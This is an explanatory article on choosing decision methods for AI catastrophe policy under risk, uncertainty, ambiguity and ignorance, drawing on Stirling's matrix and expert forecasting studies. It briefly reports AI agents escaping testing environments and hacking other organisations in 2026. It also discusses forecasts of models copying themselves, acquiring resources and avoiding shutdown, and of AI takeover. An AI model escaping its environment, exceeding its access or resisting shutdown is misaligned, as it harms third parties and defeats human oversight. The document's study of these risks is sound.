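# Choosing decision methods for AI catastrophe under risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

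## Four states of knowledge and a decision to test them on

Decision analysis is the study of how to choose among options when nobody can be sure what each option will lead to. Governments and companies use it for reservoirs, power stations, new medicines and climate policy, and analysts have begun to apply it to AI catastrophe, which here means harm from AI on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Some methods need a probability for every outcome. Others need only a range of probabilities or a list of possible outcomes, and a few assume the list is incomplete. An analyst who picks a method without first asking what the parties know and what they dispute can end up with a precise answer to a question the parties never agreed to ask.

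### Measurable and unmeasurable chances

The American economist Frank Knight drew the basic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He complained that people used "risk" both for a quantity they could measure and for something they could not. He kept "risk" for the measurable kind and called the other "uncertainty". He thought the two were so different that a measurable uncertainty "is not in effect an uncertainty at all".

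Knight wanted to explain why firms make profits when competition ought to push prices down to costs. He argued that only chances nobody can measure make prices differ from costs. Known chances can't explain profit, because a glassmaker who knows that one crate in a hundred will break can add the breakage to the price, and so can every rival. Policy analysts have mostly dropped the theory of profit but kept its underlying idea, that people can plan around a measured chance much as they plan around a cost.

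Forty years later Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, found a case in which the distinction changes the choices careful people make. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black and yellow in an unknown proportion. In the version on EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, a player bets on a colour and receives $100 if a ball of that colour comes out. Many people would rather bet on red than on black. When the choice is instead between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", many of the same people choose "black or yellow", because they know that exactly 60 of the 90 balls win.

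Each choice looks sensible, but no single probability of drawing black, *p*, is consistent with both. Red has a probability of 1/3, so a player who prefers red to black must think *p* is less than 1/3. "Black or yellow" has a probability of 2/3 and "red or yellow" has a probability of 1 − *p*, so a player who prefers "black or yellow" must think *p* is more than 1/3. Leonard Savage's theory, the leading theory of rational choice at the time, rules out this pattern. Yellow loses on both bets in the first pair and wins on both in the second, so under this theory it should not affect either choice.

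In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) called this pattern of behaviour deliberate and orderly, not confused. He concluded that an observer could not infer meaningful probabilities from it, even roughly. He thought many of these people act as if the worst outcome were somewhat more likely than their best estimate suggests, though they do not expect it.

Bayesians reply that a probability expresses a person's degree of belief, so a person can always assign one, even to an event that has never happened. *What is Uncertainty and Why Does it Matter?* (Scoones, 2019) explains that these degrees of belief can change as new information comes in. On this view, Knight's distinction separates well-supported probabilities from poorly supported ones, and the dispute over whether AI catastrophe can have a probability is really about how poorly supported a probability can be before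 it stops being useful.

### Stirling's matrix

Knight's distinction and Ellsberg's urn both concern probabilities. The urn's possible outcomes are known, and everyone agrees that winning $100 is good. Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, added a second axis for cases where people disagree about the outcomes or their value. *Politics in the language of uncertainty* separates knowledge about probabilities from knowledge about possibilities, which covers the outcomes that could occur, the options available, and how to describe and value them all. Each kind of knowledge can be sound or problematic, which gives four states. Stirling calls the four together "incertitude".

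The methods in the table below come from *Keep it complex*, an article that Stirling published in *Nature* in 2010.

| | Possibilities agreed | Possibilities disputed or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| **Probabilities well founded** | **Risk:** conventional risk assessment, which combines probabilities and outcomes into one result | **Ambiguity:** multicriteria mapping, interactive modelling, scenario workshops, Q-method, dissensus methods |
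| **Probabilities not well founded** | **Uncertainty:** scenario analysis, sensitivity analysis, decision rules such as minimising regret | **Ignorance:** preference for reversible effects, flexible commitments, adaptable institutions and a deliberate variety of approaches |

Risk assessment works where records are long and conditions are stable. Stirling's examples are consumer products in normal use, road and airline safety, and the spread of familiar diseases. He warns that even in these fields, something unforeseen can make the figures wrong.

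Nuclear power shows how a problem can look like risk and turn out to be uncertainty. For many years, Stirling writes, regulators relied on models that put the chance of a large radioactive release from a given reactor below one in a million per year. One meltdown at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011 put the actual average at worse than one in 4,000. With about 400 reactors in the world, that rate would mean a major release roughly every ten years. The comparison is rough because a single tsunami set off all three Fukushima meltdowns and the average mixes old reactor designs with new. Counting Fukushima as one accident would halve the observed rate, but it would still be more than a hundred times the modelled rate. The regulators had a list of outcomes and a probability for each, but no good reason to trust those probabilities.

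Adding more studies doesn't always solve this. Stirling compared 63 assessments of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies, many of which gave tiny error ranges or none. Their results differed by many orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. In such cases, he recommends keeping the optimistic and pessimistic readings separate and stating the assumptions behind each. An analyst can then vary the assumptions one at a time (sensitivity analysis), or look for the option with the least regret, where regret is how much worse an option does than the best option would have done in the same circumstances.

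Ambiguity can arise even over an event that has already happened. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their testing environments and hacked other organisations. Both companies disclosed the incidents, but people disagree about how to classify them. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Act exempts research, but that people familiar with the European Commission's plans think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. It also reports that legal experts have questioned whether the Act reaches that far. Better statistics on how often agents escape would not settle this disagreement. The methods in the ambiguity cell instead compare the different framings. In Q-method, for instance, participants sort a set of statements by how far they agree with them, and the analyst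 looks for groups who sort alike.

Ignorance is harder to illustrate because any example is something people have since discovered. Stirling's example is the family of chemicals that includes CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans. They seemed inert and harmless, and damage to the ozone layer was not considered a possible risk in the early years. Dissenting scientists were the first to warn of it. Until then, people could not have assigned a probability to the damage because they had not thought of it. Methods for ignorance therefore assess the options themselves rather than their outcomes, including whether a government could undo a choice that proved to be a mistake and how much else would have to change with it.

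The matrix has weak points. A real problem can sit in several cells at once, as Stirling accepts, and because the cells describe what people know, two experts can place the same problem differently. The ambiguity cell pairs sound probabilities with disputed outcomes, but it is not obvious how anyone could have a sound probability for an outcome that people cannot agree how to describe. This cell fits past events best. A Bayesian would also deny that the two rows differ in kind. Stirling's cases are mostly ones where confidently stated numbers failed, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such numbers do well. The matrix is still modestly useful because it makes an analyst check the list of outcomes before arguing about the odds.

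Stirling's matrix uses "ambiguity" differently from economics. Since Ellsberg, economists have used the word for unknown probabilities, as in the urn. In Stirling's matrix the urn belongs under uncertainty, because the colours and prizes are clear and only the proportions are unknown. From here on, "ambiguity" has only Stirling's meaning, and "unknown probabilities" refers to the economists' case. "Uncertainty" can also confuse readers, since in everyday speech it covers doubt of any kind. Stirling (2018), in *Uncertainty*, calls the narrow sense "strict uncertainty", which is a useful label wherever the everyday meaning could mislead.

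### Deep uncertainty and the decision table

Planners who work on climate adaptation and water supply often use a broader term, "deep uncertainty". Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes it as a situation where decision makers lack full information about, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of key events, the actions open to them now and later, the outcomes of those actions, or the value of those outcomes.

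The term "deep uncertainty" covers three of Stirling's four cells, all except risk. If only the probabilities are in question, the problem is strict uncertainty. Disagreement about actions, outcomes or values is ambiguity, and actions or outcomes that nobody has thought of belong to ignorance. This breadth suits a research field but makes the term a poor diagnosis, because one group facing deep uncertainty may need a wider set of forecasts while another needs to debate what it is trying to protect.

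Helgeson also explains why standard decision theory handles some of these problems better than others. The theory starts from a table in which each row is an action, each column is a state of the world that the decision maker does not control, and each cell is the consequence of that action in that state. Orthodox theory then assigns a probability to each column and a value to each consequence, and recommends the action with the highest probability-weighted average value. Other rules require less knowledge. One compares actions by their worst consequences and needs no probabilities; others replace the single probability with a set. But Helgeson points out that nearly all of them still require a finished table. To complete it, people must identify every action worth considering and every contingency that matters, and divide up the possibilities finely enough to see how each action would turn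 out. The rules therefore help with risk and strict uncertainty, whereas ambiguity and ignorance cause problems earlier, when people are drawing up the table.

### The licensing example

Applying every method to the same small, invented decision lets us compare them on equal terms. A government must choose a policy for the most capable AI models. Under **No rule**, developers train and release models as they see fit. Under a **Staged rule**, they need approval at each step, and the tests get harder as the models become more capable. Under a **Halt**, nobody may build models more capable than today's.

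All three have rough counterparts in real policy. Having no rule resembles the federal position in the United States in September 2026. Congress had so far done little to rein in the industry, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

The European Union's rules loosely resemble the Staged rule. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, it may also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can use these powers when something looks wrong, but they don't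 require a developer to obtain a licence first.

The nearest match to the Halt is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 and which has not become law. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Other advanced development would pause until a new federal agency had set clear rules. Firms would then have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). For everything short of superintelligence, the Halt would therefore give way to something like a Staged rule.

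The next table gives the losses under each option. **The numbers are invented**, and only their relative sizes matter. A loss includes both harm from AI and the downsides of the policy, such as delayed or lost benefits.

| Option | Loss if AI would prove catastrophic without a rule | Loss if it would not |
|---|---:|---:|
| No rule | 1,000 | 0 |
| Staged rule | 400 | 10 |
| Halt | 100 | 60 |

The column heading "would prove catastrophic without a rule" is clumsy, but it describes how dangerous the technology is, which stays the same whichever row the government picks. If the columns were "catastrophe happens" and "no catastrophe happens", the government's choice would change the probability of each outcome, since a rule is meant to make catastrophe less likely. Decision theorists advise against tables in which the choice of row affects the probabilities of the columns.

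The smallest loss comes from Halt if AI is dangerous in this sense and from No rule if it is not. The Staged rule comes second in both columns, yet it can still be the best choice. If everyone accepts a probability of one in ten for the first column, the average loss is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100 for No rule, 0.1 × 400 + 0.9 × 10 = 49 for the Staged rule, and 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60 = 64 for Halt.

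That calculation treats the decision as one under risk. If the officials have no probability they trust, they face strict uncertainty and can still use the table but can no longer take the average. Under ambiguity, they disagree about the table itself. An official who thinks a year's delay to new medicines is a grave harm will want a figure well above 60 for the Halt, and a colleague who counts the slow erosion of democratic control as a catastrophe will read the first column differently from one who counts only deaths. Others may ask why the table has three rows rather than five. Under ignorance, the table is missing a column for a possibility that none of the officials can identify.

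## Sorting a disagreement about AI catastrophe

Suppose one official in the licensing example puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 20% and another puts it at a fraction of 1%. They may be reading the same evidence differently. Or one may mean human extinction while the other means any disaster that kills millions. In that case research won't help, and they should first agree on what "catastrophe" means.

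### Four questions

An analyst can sort most disagreements of this kind by asking four questions in order:

1. Do the parties mean the same event and the same date? If not, they need a shared definition before anyone compares probabilities.
2. Do they list the same outcomes and value them in the same way? If not, they face ambiguity.
3. Would records or a tested model settle the probability? If not, they face strict uncertainty.
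4. Is the list of outcomes complete enough to use? If not, they face ignorance.

If all four answers are yes, the problem is one of risk. If several are no, the parties need more than one method.

Wording alone can produce a large gap between forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for an even chance that machines could outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also depends on businesses putting the machines to work, it was 2116. Two people who each quoted one of these dates would seem to disagree by 69 years.

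The fourth question needs a practical interpretation, because nobody can prove that a list of outcomes is complete. The list is complete enough if adding another plausible outcome would not change which option the officials prefer.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, uses a similar scheme to sort arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. Definitions belong under the first question here, morals under the second, and facts and causes mostly under the third. None of the paper's categories matches the fourth, because people can't argue about a harm that nobody has thought of.

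### An eight-week argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The project was a follow-up to the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Eleven participants were sceptics, of whom nine were "superforecasters" (generalists with strong forecasting records) and two were domain experts. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and most of them were safety researchers or generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of this group.

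Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues defined this as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy is smaller than $1 trillion a year. Neither mass death nor a lasting loss of human control would be enough on its own to meet this definition.

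For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on a forum and held regular one-to-one video calls with someone from the other camp. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. On the calls, each person tried to summarise the other's view and find "cruxes", which are questions, usually answerable by 2030, whose answers would change their minds.

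The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4's release.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, since each camp could list the other's main arguments fairly accurately. Beliefs often change little in projects like this one. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had worked with an intellectual opponent described some change in belief, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated.

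The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed with each other, so their medians show how far apart two camps were in 2023, not what experts in general believed then or believe now.

### Where the gap comes from

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about other events and longer periods. In this table, "wider harms" means extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

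| Event caused by AI | Sceptics' median | Concerned median | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 | 167 |
| Death of over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 | 32 |
| Wider harms before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27 | 4.6 |
| Wider harms over the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |

A difference in **definition** can't explain the gap in the top row, because both camps answered the same question. With a broader definition, the ratio between their estimates falls from 167 to less than 5, but the gap in percentage points grows. Careless wording could also make the camps seem much closer than they are, for example if a sceptic quoted 7.6% for wider harms and a concerned researcher quoted 20% for existential catastrophe.

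**Timing** accounts for more of the disagreement. The gap on wider harms is 27 percentage points for this century but 10 over 1,000 years. The concerned group put a 35% probability on such harms before 2100, 3% on the following century and 1% on the rest of the millennium, while the sceptics put 7.6%, 12% and 20%. The sceptics' figures add up to more than their 30% median for the whole period because medians from separate questions need not sum. The agreement over 1,000 years is weak evidence, because nobody has a record of forecasting that far ahead. Timing still matters to a government, which has less reason to act now if it expects the danger in three centuries.

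**Evidence** due by 2030 would close little of the gap. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The calculation for one typical pair of participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, shows how such a crux works:

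- Blake, a sceptic, starts at 0.2% and Yael, who is concerned, at 22.9%, so they are 22.7 points apart.
- If evaluators find these abilities, Yael goes up to 30.5% and Blake to only 0.22%. The gap grows to about 30.3 points.
- If they don't, Yael drops to 19.4% and Blake stays near 0.2%, which leaves a gap of about 19.2 points.
- Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combine into about 22%. The expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points.

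That gap is roughly one point smaller than at the start. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at about 5%. Most of the reduction comes from the case where evaluators find nothing and the concerned side becomes less worried.

The figure is so small partly because of arithmetic. A sceptic who puts the probability at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already the whole 0.1%. Evidence could still have a larger effect than 5% by 2030, since the researchers didn't ask what participants would think if several surprising things happened together.

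The conditional forecasts were also unstable. One question was whether AI would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After spending about ten minutes on it, concerned participants gave a median 37% chance of existential catastrophe if such events occurred. After about an hour on a later version, their median was 17%, lower than their starting point.

Participants also interpreted the same event in opposite ways. Asked about a year of world economic growth above 15% before 2070, ten said it would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was close.

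Rosenberg and colleagues call much of the remaining disagreement a difference in **worldview**. Sceptics tended to think that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants thought that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. Both groups multiplied a chain of probabilities, but the sceptics took survival as their starting point, while the concerned participants took extinction.

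A theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann helps explain why talking didn't resolve this. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* sets out, rational Bayesians cannot disagree if they start from identical beliefs and it is common knowledge among them what each now believes and that all are rational. People who keep disagreeing must fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Here the two camps clearly started with different beliefs and trusted different people. Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for each camp was whether experts on its own side would change their minds. If leading safety researchers halved their estimates of the danger, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs.

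"Worldview" may still be too strong a word for this. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noted that nobody had checked whether the concerned group trusted long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If the group trusts such arguments only for AI, that could be special pleading. Another reader replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to build such an argument, whatever their temperament. Both points are fair, and we can't decide between them from the study.

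The gap would change which option looks best to the officials in the licensing example. If they put 0.12% into their table, the average losses are about 1 for No rule, 10 for the Staged rule and 60 for the Halt, so No rule does best. At 20% the losses are 200, 88 and 68, so the Halt does best. But neither figure really belongs in that table, because its first column is about how dangerous AI would be without a rule, and the forecasters allowed for whatever rules they expected governments to adopt. An official who used either figure there would fail the first of the four questions.

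### When the definitions are fixed

Sarma and colleagues reviewed existing work on a related dispute, over when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They conclude that different definitions explain only some of the disagreement. Even people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Language models wrote most of the report's draft under the researchers' direction. The report is useful here mainly for showing which disagreements evidence could settle.

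Sarma and colleagues identify three cruxes. One, about capability, is whether more computing power and data will be enough or AI needs fundamentally new methods. Optimists about scale point out that models have improved predictably as they have grown by several orders of magnitude. Doubters reply that the models lack causal reasoning, and that developers may run out of good human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Sarma and colleagues think the best test is whether larger models can handle truly new problems.

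Diffusion, or how fast capable AI would change the economy, is harder to settle. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity. Self-reports don't help much. In a trial by METR, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools than without them, yet believed they had been 20% faster. Those tools date from early 2025, and people who expect rapid change argue that much more capable systems could solve their own deployment problems. Sarma and colleagues accept that current figures fit both rapid and slow change.

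Their remaining crux is "takeoff", how fast AI improves once it reaches human level. Some people think that if AI can do most AI research, years of progress might take months. Others expect a more gradual process, or think that shortages of hardware, data or ideas will slow it down. The most useful evidence would be the share of research at leading companies that AI already does, but the companies hold most of those records. An insider may therefore have a fairly good basis for a forecast when an outsider has almost none.

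These cruxes concern when powerful AI will arrive, and people who agree on that can still disagree about catastrophe. In the 2023 project, both camps gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, but their forecasts of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of 167.

### Four disputes and their cells

The table applies the test to four disputes about AI. The answers are judgements, and a reader could reasonably change some of them.

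| Dispute | Same event and date? | Same outcomes and values? | Records or tested model? | List complete enough? | Main cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided cyberattack | Yes, once the parties fix the scale | Mostly | Only for common attacks | Only for common attacks | Risk, uncertainty |
| Loss of control by 2100 | Often not | Partly | No | Doubtful | Uncertainty, some ambiguity |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Rarely | No | No | Doubtful | Ambiguity, uncertainty |
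| Harms not yet described | No event to define | Cannot say | No | No | Ignorance |

**Cyberattacks** range from fraud to the collapse of a power grid. Security firms and insurers have long records of the common kinds, so an analyst can treat AI's effect on those roughly as a risk, while watching for changes in attackers' methods. No such record exists for an attack that kills millions. On a question about cyberattacks by 2030, the two camps in the 2023 project gave odds of 10% and 20%, but the answer would hardly have changed either camp's view of existential catastrophe. People can therefore have a real, measurable disagreement about cyberattacks that isn't part of their disagreement about extinction.

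Disputes about **loss of control** often fail the first question. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive would not count as an existential catastrophe under the 2023 definition, and one concerned participant lowered their forecast partly because they had come to think takeover was the more likely outcome. Someone who cares mainly about human control could mistake that lower forecast for good news. Once the outcome is clearly defined, the dispute is mostly a case of strict uncertainty, because there are no past cases to count and no tested model.

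The dispute about **gradual loss of influence** is more about values, because the two sides would still disagree about whether to prevent it even if they knew when it would happen. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics, and three of the eleven sceptics said never. Some participants did not think this would necessarily be bad, and some sceptics expected humans and AI to merge gradually in a way that didn't fit the survey's categories.

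**Harms not yet described** have no odds to argue about, but people can still identify them. Stirling gives the example of BSE and related brain diseases, where the authorities were slow to accept that infection could spread through the food chain in new ways. Once dissenters' warnings had brought that possibility into consideration, it became a matter of uncertainty, which research could reduce.

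Evidence can also make a problem harder to classify. Reactor accidents looked like a risk until Chernobyl and Fukushima showed that the models were wrong. The AI agents' escapes in the summer of 2026 gave people a real case to study, which helps with the third question, but people now also disagree about how to classify the escapes, which falls under the second. The escapes don't by themselves settle the METR crux, because that requires an evaluator to find all three abilities.

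### Putting a dispute in the wrong cell

The 63 energy studies that Stirling compared show what happens when analysts treat a problem as risk too soon. A minister who read just one of them would often have seen a precise figure and had no reason to doubt it, but results across the studies differed by many orders of magnitude. Analysts can easily check for this in almost any subject by comparing the range within each study with the spread between studies.

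AI forecasts fail the same check. By the end of the 2023 project, the sceptics' median forecast was 0.12%, but their individual forecasts ran from 0.0001% to 2%, a 20,000-fold spread. The concerned group's ran from 2.4% to 55%. A briefing that quoted only one camp's median would suggest far more agreement than there was.

To find out why estimates vary widely, the analyst has to read the assumptions behind them. Energy analysts, for example, could differ because they used different probabilities or because they disagreed about which kinds of damage to count. More data might help with the probabilities, but choosing what to count is partly a matter of values.

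Mistakes in the other direction also do harm. An official who treats all AI-aided crime as deeply uncertain ignores useful records of fraud and break-ins. If citizens disagree about whether it would be bad for AI to displace humans, a government that commissions another forecast of when that will happen spends money and time on the wrong question.

### Who decides the cell

The four questions help show that the matrix's right-hand column wrongly groups disputed outcomes with incomplete lists of outcomes. Read literally, the matrix would classify two officials' situation as ignorance if they disagreed about the value of human control and lacked good probabilities, even if neither had overlooked anything. It is better to record ambiguity and uncertainty separately, and to keep "ignorance" for cases where the list may be missing something.

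The borders between cells are also gradual, and nobody can say how many years of records turn uncertainty into risk. This matters because the people who choose the cell often have a stake in the result. A company that wants to avoid regulation may insist on solid probabilities before anyone acts, while a campaigner may stress unknown harms to justify a ban.

Officials can have their own preference, usually for a single answer. In 1999 Stirling and colleagues studied how leading science advisers judged genetically modified crops, and showed how the ranking of options changed with each adviser's assumptions. Civil servants told Stirling that results in this form would be "absolutely no use", but Mo Mowlam, the minister responsible, welcomed them. Although this is one researcher's recollection of one case, it suggests that advisers may simplify a dispute more than the decision maker wants.

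Handing the choice to an expert panel won't necessarily help. One crux in the 2023 project was whether experts chosen by the concerned camp would judge that there was a theoretical solution to the problem of making AI follow human intentions. If they did, the concerned group's median would have fallen to 2%, while the sceptics' would not have changed. A panel from one camp would probably have as little influence over the other if it declared that a dispute was really about risk or about ignorance.

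A more promising approach is to have each party answer the four questions separately and publish its answers with reasons. Stirling points to the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates and reports its members' differing recommendations and reasons. The committee still reaches a decision, and outsiders can see what its members disagreed about.

In the licensing example, classifying the problem as risk or uncertainty can change which policy the officials choose. If they treat it as risk and accept a one-in-ten chance that AI would prove catastrophic without a rule, the Staged rule has the lowest average loss, at 49. If they treat it as uncertainty, rejecting that probability as unfounded and comparing only the worst outcomes, the Halt has the lowest loss, at 100, compared with 400 for the Staged rule and 1,000 for no rule. Officials therefore have a reason to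 choose the classification that favors the policy they want.

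## Eliciting a probability and judging how far to trust it

Officials who treat the licensing decision as one under risk need a probability of AI catastrophe. They can't get one by counting past cases, so they have to ask people for their judgement. Elicitation is a structured way of asking, with steps that guard against the mistakes people tend to make when they simply name a number.

### From a question to a number

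The organisers first define the event, including a threshold and a deadline. Public estimates of AI catastrophe often lack one or the other. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists three estimates from AI researchers. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but gave no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these estimates would be meaningless because they don't share a deadline or the same conditions.

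*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* used a much more specific question. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, which rose to 1.5% if language models had gained several specific abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Because both estimates are for the same event, the difference shows how much risk the experts think those abilities would add.

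The choice of experts can matter as much as the question. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% for a similar question put to the audience at a Harvard event. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk.

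Participants then train on questions with known answers, and most learn that their ranges are too narrow. When people say they are 90% sure that a value lies within some range, it usually falls outside that range much more than 10% of the time.

Each participant then writes down a private estimate with reasons, so that nobody copies the first or loudest speaker. The group sees the anonymous answers and discusses them, mainly to find out whether anyone misread the question or knows something the others don't. Everyone gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these into one figure.

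Once the outcome is known, the organisers can score the forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the event occurred, a forecaster who gave it 80% scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, and one who gave it 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. It penalises confident mistakes much more heavily, and a forecaster who gave 0% to an event that occurred gets an infinite penalty. Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

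### Three protocols and two records

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") follows these steps closely. Researchers in Australia developed it for small groups of experts. Participants usually give the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, which makes them consider how the value could be lower or higher. The organisers then normally average the second-round estimates with equal weights, which is quick and fair but gives poor judges as much influence as good ones.

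Roger Cooke designed a method that gives more weight to better judges. Experts answer test questions from their own field, to which only the organisers know the answers. For each question, they give a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that they see a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. Over 20 questions, about 18 true answers should fall between an expert's low and high values. An expert whose ranges contain only ten is overconfident and gets little or no weight. Among experts who pass, those with narrower ranges get more weight.

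In a forecasting tournament, many people answer many questions over months or years, and the organisers score their forecasts as the outcomes become known. The scores can show who forecasts well, but only on questions that resolve soon enough to score.

Climate scientists have used Cooke's method on a problem that also lacks direct precedents. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published the judgements of 22 specialists on how much melting ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100. For 5°C of warming, the combined judgements gave a median of 51 cm and a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. After adding other causes, such as the expansion of warmer water, the researchers put a total rise of over two metres within the 90% range. Two metres is more than twice the upper value in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2013 report. A city planning sea walls can use these high estimates,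 although nobody will know for decades whether the experts were right.

Ryan Wiser and colleagues asked experts in 2015 how far the cost of wind power would fall, and asked again in 2020. Costs had fallen much faster than the first panel predicted, and the second panel's forecast for 2050 was about half the first panel's. The experts had decades of cost data and were still badly wrong within five years, but repeating the survey let them correct the error. Experts on AI catastrophe have neither the physics that ice specialists rely on nor the steady feedback that wind experts get. Cooke's method would also be hard to apply, because it is unclear which test questions would show that someone is good at judging the chance of an AI takeover.

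### The 2022 tournament

The largest structured attempt so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. One question was whether AI would cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, by 2100. The median probability was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

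Estimates also varied widely within each group. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. For a less extreme event, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the median was 12% among the experts and about 2% among the superforecasters.

Nobody can reward a correct forecast of extinction, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting other people's forecasts, on the theory that careful people seeking the same truth will expect each other to get close to it. They also offered incentives for persuasive arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side moved the other much. The later eight-week project with 22 people had much the same result.

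Karger and colleagues think this is easier to explain if people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them than if they patiently weigh clues about the distant future. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts over long periods but not short ones, and overestimated how worried others were.

The figures are also easy to misquote. In the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger recalled the medians for extinction from AI as 6% and 1%, but those are the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause. He also said that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the numbers could be too high or too low.

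### What the first results showed

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
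| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people overestimated progress on climate technology, so general optimism or pessimism about technology doesn't explain the mistake. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

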